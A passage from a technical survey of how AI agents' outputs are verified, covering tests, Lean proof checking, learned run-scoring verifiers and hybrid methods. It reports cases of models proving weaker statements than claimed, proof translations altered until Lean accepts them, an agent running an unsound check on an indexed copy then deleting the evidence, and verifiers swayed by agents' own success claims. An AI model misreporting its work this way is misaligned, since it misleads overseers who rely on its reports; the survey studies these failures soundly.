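| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
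| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved issues was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents vary about this much between identical runs. The results do not prove that tests are useless. Kimi's data are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and agents without new test files could still run the project's tests or try short commands.

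Chen and colleagues measured how test writing relates to the success of a single run, but not how well such tests would choose between finished runs. One likely weakness is that the same model writes the code and the test. If it misreads the issue, its test may expect the wrong behavior its code produces. Yin argues that a check provides objective evidence only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system it checks. Running a test meets this condition, but the test's expected result may share the model's errors.

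### Proof checkers

Lean is a language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by fixed rules. A verified proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, whereas a test suite checks only a sample of cases.

If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof, so the precision ceiling is 100%. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a valid Lean proof, three million attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the kernel will accept it. With a verifier that accepts one in every thousand wrong attempts, only about 0.1% of the accepted attempts would be correct. Exact checking makes very long searches worthwhile, even when almost every attempt fails.

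AI systems have recently had some of their greatest successes in this setting. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an n × n table of numbers. Calculating the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic proved that the permanent takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) of these operations, where Ω leaves out a constant factor. Since n^c equals exp(c log n), this number eventually exceeds every power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives the same conclusion.

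Both proofs come with Lean versions. Aaronson writes that these certify correctness well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand. Machine checking matters even more when a proof is too long to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models a few days earlier to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

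### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel checks a proof against the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem people have in mind. Yin points out that when a model writes the formal statement, the verifier's guarantee covers the proof but not the model's reading of the problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives the same warning.

A misstatement can be easy to overlook. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an attempted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel offers some protection here, since a false statement can't be proved. A misstatement that is true but much easier to prove than the real problem is more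 dangerous.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a flawed formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The flawed version tests whether two primes add up to a target by checking that their sum minus the target is 0. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0, so 3 and 3 pass for a target of 20 because 6 − 20 = 0. The same pair passes for every even target from 6 upwards, which makes the proof trivial. Six kernel checks accepted it, although an ordinary calculation showed that the pair was wrong for 999,997 of 999,998 targets, all except 6.

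Formal proofs can also prove less than a reader might assume. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers aims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Anyone who accepted a paper's main theorem because the paper came with Lean code would be accepting about 38 theorems without a formal check.

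Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but it is not always quick. The AI company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

One safeguard is to settle the statement before searching for a proof. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system of agents that translates the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. Separate agents write and review each statement and compare it with the paper. The system then records a digital fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can weaken it unnoticed. On three published papers with known errors, the system found each error at the step named in the published correction. Without this procedure,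 the same model reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions. The comparison with the paper still depends on a model's judgement, so only part of this check is deterministic.

Even when the theorem is stated correctly, a Lean proof does not show that the written proof beside it is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the argument in its paper. A model translating a proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Readers can rely on the Lean proof to establish that the theorem is true if its statement is right, but they need to check the written argument separately before building on it.

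### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel is a program, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding its bugs. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. A second, independently written checker, in a version one week out of date, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

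Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), which makes it harder for one mistake to go unnoticed. For one of them, con-leche, Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the program and a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent and the software that runs the kernel works correctly. According to con-leche's creator, mathematicians used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

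Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but Lean's manual still treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. This is sensible for a long automated search, because a single exploitable bug would let any number of false proofs pass.

### Formal checks of an agent's plan

Lean can check how the steps of an agent's plan fit together, even though most of what agents do involves no theorem to prove. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes down what each step requires and what it should produce, and Lean checks that earlier steps supply everything later ones require. For example, Lean can detect a step that reads a data field no earlier step creates.

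A pass guarantees that the plan is consistent, assuming the model carries out every step correctly, but not that the result will be right. A plan that fails may still work. Plans that passed did 11.9% better on average than plans that failed, across software issues and questions about research papers. The system checks the output of each step to find where a run went wrong. Lean or an ordinary program can check precise requirements, such as a valid data format. Wang and colleagues use a language model to judge requirements that exist only in words.

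## Learned verifiers that read the run and score it

When requirements aren't stated precisely enough for a test or a formal check, a language model can read the record of a run and judge whether the agent did the task. This requires no test suite or copy of the environment, and the model can give different scores to two runs that both pass the available tests. However, the model may misread the record, and it cannot find out what the record leaves out.

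### What these verifiers read and how they learn

An *outcome verifier* gives one score to a whole attempt. Developers train it on finished attempts labeled right or wrong, as Cobbe and colleagues did with solutions to math problems. For software agents, developers get the labels by running each issue's tests on the attempted fixes. The trained verifier can then judge fixes for new issues that have no tests.

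A *step verifier*, or process reward model, scores individual steps. Its labels are harder to get, because tests check only the final result. Some developers give every step its run's label, but *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this as noisy. A successful run may contain useless steps, and a failed run may go wrong only at the end.

Many verifiers get their score from a yes-or-no question. The system asks the model whether the run succeeded and reads the probability it gives to each answer as the next word:

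score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the probabilities are 0.6 for yes and 0.2 for no, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.75. Developers train such a verifier by showing the model many runs and teaching it to predict the right word.

A verifier that gives its score immediately cannot reason through a long run first. A *generative verifier* writes an analysis before its verdict, which takes longer but can catch errors that take several steps of reasoning to find. Some papers also use the term for models that only answer yes or no, because these models still predict a word. Instead of training a verifier, developers can prompt a general-purpose model to score the run.

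### Ranking runs and estimating their chances

A verifier can rank runs well and still give unrealistic probabilities. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the same run is selected, but a run with a 90% chance of being correct now scores 0.45. *Calibration* is the agreement between scores and success rates. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the runs it scores near 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping runs by score, taking the difference between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averaging these differences.

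Good calibration doesn't guarantee good selection either. A verifier that scores every run with its task's solve rate is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between runs of the same task because they all get the same score.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, compared these properties in yes/no verifiers for software agents. Their own verifier, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and reads the full run. They trained it on runs by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models, with labels from the issues' tests. In the evaluation, agents attempted each issue in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, and the system submitted the run that the verifier scored highest. The table compares SWE-RM with two earlier verifiers on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solved 51.6% of the issues with a single run.

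| Verifier | AUC | Calibration error | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE, execution-free part | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

SWE-Gym's verifier separated correct runs from wrong ones almost as well as SWE-RM by AUC, but the runs it chose succeeded no more often than a single run. With the stronger agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-RM raised success from the single-run rate of 67.0% to 74.6%, while both earlier verifiers lowered it slightly.

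One likely reason is that Shum and colleagues calculated the AUC over the runs of all issues together. Iyengar's analysis showed that a verifier can do well on that measure by recognising easy issues. Another likely reason is that earlier verifiers mostly handled up to 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the runs fit within that limit. When Shum and colleagues varied the limit for their own verifier, best@32 rose from 67.4% at 32,000 tokens to 74.4% at 256,000, where every run fit.

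A verifier can select runs well even when its scores are very poorly calibrated. In one experiment, a verifier trained on eight failed runs for every successful one had a calibration error of 0.541 on Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs. Training on two successful runs for every failed one reduced the error to 0.121, but Best@32 barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.0%.

Calibration matters when the system is allowed to submit nothing. The system then submits a result only if its probability of being correct is above a minimum, which depends on how much harm an error would do. It can compare a calibrated score directly with that minimum, but with an uncalibrated score it first has to work out which score corresponds to that probability.

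Calibration may also matter when the scores are used as rewards to train an agent. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers, A and B, which improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training on A's scores steadily improved the agent, while training on B's became unstable and collapsed. Training uses every run's score, so errors on low-ranked runs also affect the agent. A had about a third of B's calibration error, but its AUC was also 0.095 higher, so either or both differences could explain the result.

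In the same experiments, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 runs generally chose better as the pool grew to 32, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse. This suggests that the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw with hundreds of mathematics solutions can appear with a few dozen agent runs if the verifier is poorly trained.

### Predicting a test report

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) built a generative verifier that writes the report a test suite would produce, without running the tests. They wanted to avoid setting up a working environment for every software project, which takes a lot of resources and often fails.

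The training data came from running agents in real environments, which produced 21,000 test reports, half of them from successful fixes. A larger model was given each real outcome and wrote reasoning that led to it without revealing that the outcome had been provided. The verifier then learned to write the reasoning, the report and a verdict of 0 or 1. In a comparison using 4,000 training examples, including the reasoning raised the verdict's agreement with the real tests from 57.8% to 71.2%.

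On SWE-bench Verified, using this verifier to choose among eight runs per issue raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers that use yes/no scoring did much worse on the same task. R2E-Gym's execution-free verifier reached 59.4% and stopped improving after about five runs, and a verifier from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%.

The comparison is not fair, however, because SWE-World's verifier is given the correct fix. Its input also includes the hidden tests and a summary of the bug, written by another model that saw both the fix and the tests. It is instructed to compare the agent's fix with the correct one. A team working on a new issue has none of this information. By the definition used here, the model is an imitation of the benchmark's grader, not a verifier. The gain of 13.2 points is therefore not evidence of how well a model can choose when nobody knows the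 answer.

The results show how hard it is to replace running code with reading it. On runs outside the training data, the 32-billion-parameter version agreed with the real tests 75.4% of the time. Of the fixes it passed, 77.9% were correct, and it passed 77.0% of all correct fixes. These figures imply that it also passed about 27% of the wrong ones, even though it had been given the tests and a correct solution. A 72-billion-parameter version agreed with the tests only slightly more often, at 77.0%.

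### Finer scores from an ordinary model

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from each judgement by a general-purpose model with no extra training. An ordinary judge gives each run a whole-number score, and two long runs often get the same one, as happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The method works as follows:

1. The model reads the task and two runs, and rates each run on a 20-level scale. The system ignores which level the model would write and calculates the average over all levels, weighted by their probabilities.
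2. The model repeats this several times, normally eight, and the system averages the results. This reduces random variation but leaves any consistent mistake in place.
3. The model scores three criteria separately: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs show signs of failure.
4. A tournament uses the scores to pick one run.

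As an example of the averaging, suppose a judge uses a five-level scale. For one run it puts 70% on level 5 and 30% on level 4, and for another it puts 55% on level 5 and 45% on level 4. An ordinary judge would most likely write 5 for both. The averages are 4.7 and 4.55, so the system prefers the first run. With C criteria and K repetitions, the full score is

R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

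where p(v_g) is the probability of level g under one criterion in one repetition, and φ(v_g) is the level's numerical value.

Kwok and colleagues tested each part with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They measured how often it scored a correct run above a wrong run of the same task:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 repetition to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
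| From a single criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Part of the improvement may come from counting ties as errors. A comparison counts as correct only if the correct run scores strictly higher, but breaking ties at random would get about half of them right.

How ties are counted makes a clear difference in another test by Kwok and colleagues. Users can't see GPT-5.5's probabilities, so the researchers had it write an analysis, which Gemini 2.5 Flash then used to score the runs. With a single repetition, this method was right in 80.1% of comparisons, against 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But GPT-5.5 tied in 10.9% of comparisons, and picking at random in those cases would raise its accuracy to 80.4%. The same calculation removes the advantage at 2, 4, 8 and 16 repetitions. In this test, the finer scores separated tied runs no better than chance.

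The method looks better in a test of actual selection. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved 33.0% of the issues, compared with 29.7% for an ordinary judge that scored each run separately and 23.5% without selection. Its lead over the ordinary judge was ten issues, and it used twice as many judge calls.

The tournament saves comparisons when the pool is large. First, the system arranges the runs in a random circle and compares neighbours. Each run appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, which cancels any preference the model has for a position. The system then takes the best few runs as "pivots" and compares all the others only with them. In each comparison, the difference between the two scores becomes a probability that one run is better:

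P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

Finally, the system submits the run with the highest average probability over its comparisons. For 20 runs, using three pivots takes at most 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 190. On pools of 20 Terminal-Bench runs with a pass@1 of 52.6%, three pivots gave a success rate of 66.2% and comparing every pair gave 67.4%. With five runs there are only ten pairs, so pivots save few comparisons.

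The next table shows how much of the headroom the method recovered. Zou and colleagues tested it independently on SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per issue.

| Test | Runs | Pass@1 | Selected | Oracle | Recovered headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 1 each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
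| Zou and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 by MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
| Zou and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |

These gains are small in absolute terms. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so an improvement of 3.4 points is about three tasks. In Kwok and colleagues' SWE-bench test, the 76.1% is the average score of three models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% alone, so selecting among the models' runs solved only seven more issues than always submitting Opus 4.5's run.

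Zou and colleagues had each agent's model judge its own runs, while Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge all of them. The low figure for MiniMax-M2.7 may therefore be due more to the weakness of self-judgement than to a fault in the scoring method.

### Scoring all the attempts together

Most verifiers score each attempt separately, although the other attempts can help show whether it is correct. If ten attempts reach the same answer by different routes, their agreement makes each one more credible. Majority voting uses only this agreement to choose an answer.

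In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier that uses the internal numerical states the answering model produced while writing each final answer, along with the share of attempts that gave the same answer. It doesn't read the text of the attempts. A single transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model, combines these states across all attempts and estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The verifier was trained on answers labeled as correct or incorrect.

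Kim and colleagues' verifier, which scores attempts together, selected a correct answer 58.7% of the time when given 64 attempts per problem from AMC12, a mathematics competition. The best verifier that scored attempts separately, a step verifier with 7 billion parameters, reached 55.2%. When Kim and colleagues trained their design on one attempt at a time, it did no better than a much simpler scorer, so the improvement came from giving the verifier the other attempts. The gains became clear only with 16 attempts or more.

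Kim and colleagues also found that the joint verifier was less overconfident about the winning answer than the separate verifiers were. Picking the highest score favours overrated attempts, so a verifier that is calibrated on ordinary attempts can be overconfident about the one it selects.

It is unclear whether the approach would work for agents, since all the experiments used mathematics problems. Like majority voting, it relies on a program that matches equal answers, which makes it hard to apply to software fixes. One result suggests that the approach may not need accurate matching. When Kim and colleagues replaced this program with random guesses and retrained the verifier, its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell by 1.2 points, while a method that adds up scores over matching answers lost 7.5 points.

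The verifier needs access to the answering model's internal states, which commercial services generally do not provide. But it scores 16 attempts in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads all 16 and writes out its choice takes about 130 seconds.

### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

Choosing between finished runs requires completing all of them. Zou and colleagues instead check individual actions within a single run. Their verifier, built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action that a software agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. Because this method produces only one finished run, any improvement is measured by pass@1.

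Zou and colleagues gathered alternative actions at 6,000 steps of successful runs so they could score each action instead of copying its label from the end of the run. They carried out each action to see its immediate result, then had GPT-5.6 score the action against a list of criteria. The verifier learned to predict an action's score and likely result before the action is carried out.

The table gives results for MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to a single run without a verifier and exclude the cost of the small verifier.

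| Method | Issues solved | Cost | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00× | none |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50× | none |
| Agent's own model compares actions | 75.3% | 3.35× | all |
| Small verifier, untrained | 76.9% | 1.20× | 12.6% |
| Small verifier, trained on scores only | 76.9% | 1.05× | 0.45% |
| Small verifier, trained to write criteria first | 77.2% | 1.09× | 3.4% |

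With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the last version of the verifier raised success from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

The low cost is well established, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The baseline of 75.5% has a standard deviation of 1.4 points between repeated evaluations, almost as much as the largest improvement. The version trained on scores intervened in 0.45% of steps. With about 47 steps per run, that is one intervention every five runs, which seems very few to explain seven more solved issues. The untrained model also did nearly as well as the trained ones, so the main benefit of training may be fewer requests for alternatives.

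More checking can make the agent worse. On a subset of 202 issues, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 68.5% without a verifier. The version of the verifier trained only on scores raised the rate to 72.3% when it checked fewer than 1% of the steps, but success fell to 67.2% when it checked every step. Each check can replace a good action with a worse one. The verifier learned from contrasts between the actions of weak and strong models, but the alternatives in a real run all come from the same agent and may differ only slightly.

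Scoring proposed actions could also stop a mistaken email or payment before the agent sends it, although this experiment did not test that.

### Choosing between runs on a desktop

A desktop agent's record of a run is mostly screenshots, and a judge can't easily read ten such records at once. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore turn each run into a short written account of what changed. They first called the method Behavior Best-of-N, the name used in *Surfer 2* (2025), and now call it Behavior Judge.

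A model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and describes what changed. A marker shows where the agent clicked, and an enlarged section shows the result. This guards against a common error, in which the agent tries to click "Save", misses, and carries on as if the file had been saved. Because the description is based on the screenshots and not on the agent's own account, it should show that nothing changed. A judge then reads the descriptions for all the runs, along with each run's initial and final screenshots, and picks one run in a single multiple-choice question.

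On 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in Ubuntu applications, selecting from ten runs raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9% and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Selecting from five GPT-5 runs and five Claude Opus 4.5 runs gave a success rate of 72.6%.

An adapted version of WebJudge, an earlier method, reached 50.4% when choosing among ten GPT-5 Mini runs, barely better than a single run. It scores each run separately from 1 to 5 and breaks ties at random. With ten runs and five possible scores, some runs must tie, so comparing runs directly has an advantage. The two methods may also differ in how well they summarise the screenshots, which would explain part of the gap.

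### When the record leaves out the deciding fact

These verifiers can use only what the record contains. If two runs have identical records but leave the environment in different states, a verifier must score them the same. Suppose ten runs each show a file being saved, but only four saved it to the folder the user meant, and no screenshot shows the folder. Any verifier will pick a correct run 40% of the time. A larger model, more repetitions or finer scores cannot improve on that, because the runs differ only in where the file was saved, and the record leaves that out.

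Screenshots make such omissions likely, since they show only the visible part of the screen. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wait three seconds after an action before taking the second screenshot, which gives a slow page time to load but misses anything that happens later. A mistake also goes unrecorded if the agent never opens the file that contains it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark of 108 long tasks, analysed the runs of four models that completed between 4.6% and 14.0% of the tasks, and found that failures often came from relying on an incomplete view of the state or not checking the outcome.

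Kwok and colleagues describe a case where the record shows a passing check, but the check was the wrong one. The Terminal-Bench task query-optimize asks the agent to rewrite a slow database query so that it runs faster and returns the same output. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the task twice. Both runs ended with a comparison showing that the old and new outputs matched, but the hidden grader accepted only one of them.

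In the correct run, the agent let the original query finish, which took five minutes and three seconds, and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, the agent stopped the original query twice, the second time after five minutes and two seconds. It then copied the database, added indexes to the copy to speed up searches, and ran the original query there. The output matched what the new query had returned on the real database. The agent then deleted the copy and both output files.

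This comparison was unreliable because the query sorts its results and returns only the first 500. When rows tie in the sort order, the database may list them differently depending on whether it has indexes, so the first 500 can include different rows.

Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the problem when judging the two runs but described the correct run as only slightly better. On a 1-to-5 scale, it scored the correct run higher in 12 of 100 trials and tied the two in the other 88. With a probability-weighted score on 20 levels, it scored the correct run higher in 77 trials and the wrong one higher in 23. Even a perfect reader could have concluded only that the failed run's check was unsound, not that its query was wrong, because the run's record never shows what the original query returns on the real database. A verifier that could run both queries could check this in a little over five minutes.

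## Hybrid verifiers that combine execution with model judgement

A hybrid verifier uses both tests and a model that reads the record of the agent's work, so that each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Many competing fixes can pass the same tests, and a model may accept an agent's incorrect report of success.

### R2E-Gym's combined score

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests each kind of verifier alone and then both together on the same runs, so we can see why combining them helps. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had it attempt every issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times.

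The execution-based half uses a second agent that only writes tests. It explores the project, looks at the existing tests, and writes a script of ten new ones to check whether a patch fixes the issue. The system also runs the project's own regression tests. A patch that does worse on the regression tests than the best patch in the pool scores zero, and every other patch gets one point for each generated test it passes.

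The execution-free half is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the whole run and the final patch, and scores them with the yes/no method. The hybrid first discards every run outside the n highest yes/no scores. For the rest,

combined score = generated tests passed + yes/no score

The first term is a whole number and the second lies between 0 and 1, so among the remaining runs the model's score only breaks ties. Suppose there are four patches and n is 3:

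| Patch | Tests passed | Yes/no score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| B | 8 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| C | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| D | 9 | 0.1 | discarded |

The hybrid chooses B. The tests alone would have chosen D, and the model alone would have chosen A.

Both verifiers stalled near 43% when they worked alone, while the hybrid reached 51.0%:

| Selection from 26 runs | Issues solved | Recovered headroom |
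|---|---|---|
| None (a single run) | 34.4% | 0% |
| Yes/no score alone | 42.8% | 28% |
| Regression and generated tests alone | 43.7% | 31% |
| Yes/no score with regression tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Hybrid without the first filter | 49.8% | 51% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selection (pass@26) | 64.4% | 100% |

More than half of the hybrid's advantage over the yes/no score came from regression tests, which the project already had. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the tests came from breaking ties. The first filter added only 1.2 points, or about six issues.

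The tie-breaking matters because few of the generated tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. Many passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug, and many failed even on the correct fix, mainly because of errors in the tests. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. However, this measure is strict. It counts a test as useless if nine of ten wrong patches fail it but the tenth passes along with the correct ones, even though such a test would help a great deal in choosing a patch.

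Some tests even favor wrong patches. Jain and colleagues call a test "toxic" if at least one wrong patch passes it and no correct patch does. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the generated tests were toxic. One toxic test can decide which patch is selected when the patches are otherwise tied.

The yes/no model has a different weakness. Jain and colleagues conclude that it relies on the agent's own account of its work, because its success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when they trained it to read only the patch, without the rest of the run. They also examined a wrong fix to SymPy that the model had accepted. The model's attention was highest on two passages, in which the agent said that the fix worked and that it had covered the edge cases.

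Neither result proves that the model relies too much on the agent's claims. A run also contains the output of commands, including any tests the agent ran, which is real evidence about the patch. Attention is also only a rough guide to what determines a model's answer. But if the model does rely too much on the agent's claims, running tests is a good remedy.

Adding tests can also help more than adding patches. Increasing the number of patch-writing runs per issue from 16 to 21 raised the hybrid's success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 patches and adding five test-writing runs, which are usually cheaper, raised it to 49.3%. The two results differ by only four or five issues, so the advantage may not hold for other agents.

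R2E-Gym's absolute scores are low by current standards. *Inference and Verification*, a documentation page for the Uni-Agent toolkit, lists 65.6% for a single attempt by Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than R2E-Gym's. Even perfect selection from R2E-Gym's 26 runs would have scored slightly less.

### Checklists written from the code

Generated tests are useful only if they run and have the right expected results. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent write a checklist instead. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the project and writes about 20 requirements. They cover where the change belongs, what the issue asks for, how the program should behave, and whether the patch does anything improper, such as weakening existing tests. Each requirement has a weight w from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch,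 without running it, and gives each requirement a mark s of 1 or 0:

score = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

This verifier uses the environment to decide what to check and a model to do the checking. Raghavendra and colleagues compared it with other methods on 16 runs per issue from each of two agents. All the methods had access only to the patches, not to the runs that produced them.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Recovered headroom | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recovered headroom |
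|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to a fix by Claude | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 judges each patch directly | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The exploration helped, since the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder when Claude wrote the checklist from the issue's description alone. For 16 patches, checklists cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for tests.

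The test-based method in the table used only generated tests, without the regression tests and tie-breaking that accounted for most of R2E-Gym's improvement, so the table does not show that checklists are better than a good set of tests. In a further experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining the checklist with the generated tests worked better than using either alone, which agrees with R2E-Gym's result.

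A checklist can catch mistakes that a benchmark's tests miss. In one issue from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset plot crashed the program. An agent stopped the crash by returning a box of size zero, and its patch passed the hidden tests. But the program then ignored the inset when it laid out the saved figure, so the patch failed the checklist's requirement that the inset keep its position and size.

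The same checklist also required the patch to set a particular variable before a particular function call, so a correct patch that worked differently would lose points. Such requirements seem common, since even the human-written fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists.

To see how often the strictness is useful, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the requirements failed by patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. In a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 judged that 54% of these requirements pointed to a plausible problem, such as a missed edge case, and 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 had also marked the checklists, so human reviewers might find fewer of its objections convincing.

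### Filtering runs before testing them

Reading long runs is expensive. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, measured the cost for the agent DeepSWE-Preview, which uses a hybrid verifier similar to R2E-Gym's. Producing 16 runs took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing one of them took more than a million. The verifier works in four stages:

1. A yes/no model reads all 16 runs and keeps the better half.
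2. Regression tests remove patches that break existing features.
3. Generated tests narrow the pool further.
4. The yes/no scores from the first stage decide between the patches that are left.

LatentSift makes the first stage cheaper by reusing the internal numerical states, or hidden states, that the agent's model has already calculated. It averages these states at each step, separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. It compares the averages with those from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs on other projects. For step t, it calculates

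m_t = distance to nearest failed state − distance to nearest successful state

A positive value means that the step looks more like part of a successful run. The system averages these values over the run, giving later steps more weight:

q = Σ t × m_t / Σ t

It then ranks the issue's runs by q separately for reasoning, tool calls and output, and uses each run's worst rank. A run with promising reasoning but output typical of failures therefore ranks low. The final score averages this rank with the rank from a small scorer trained on the same states. The top half of the runs go on to the tests, and the yes/no model reads only the runs that remain, about four per issue.

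| Agent | Best@16, original | Best@16, LatentSift | Verification tokens, original | Verification tokens, LatentSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 930,000 | 467,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 32 billion parameters | 46.6% | 47.7% | 600,000 | 305,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 14 billion parameters | 43.3% | 43.0% | 575,000 | 291,000 |

LatentSift cut the tokens used for verification by about half or more, while success rates changed by at most 1.2 points, or about six issues. On the runs of R2E-Gym's larger agent, a better yes/no model affected the success rate more than LatentSift did. Using DeepSWE's verifier in the original four stages solved 49.7% of the issues, though it saved no tokens.

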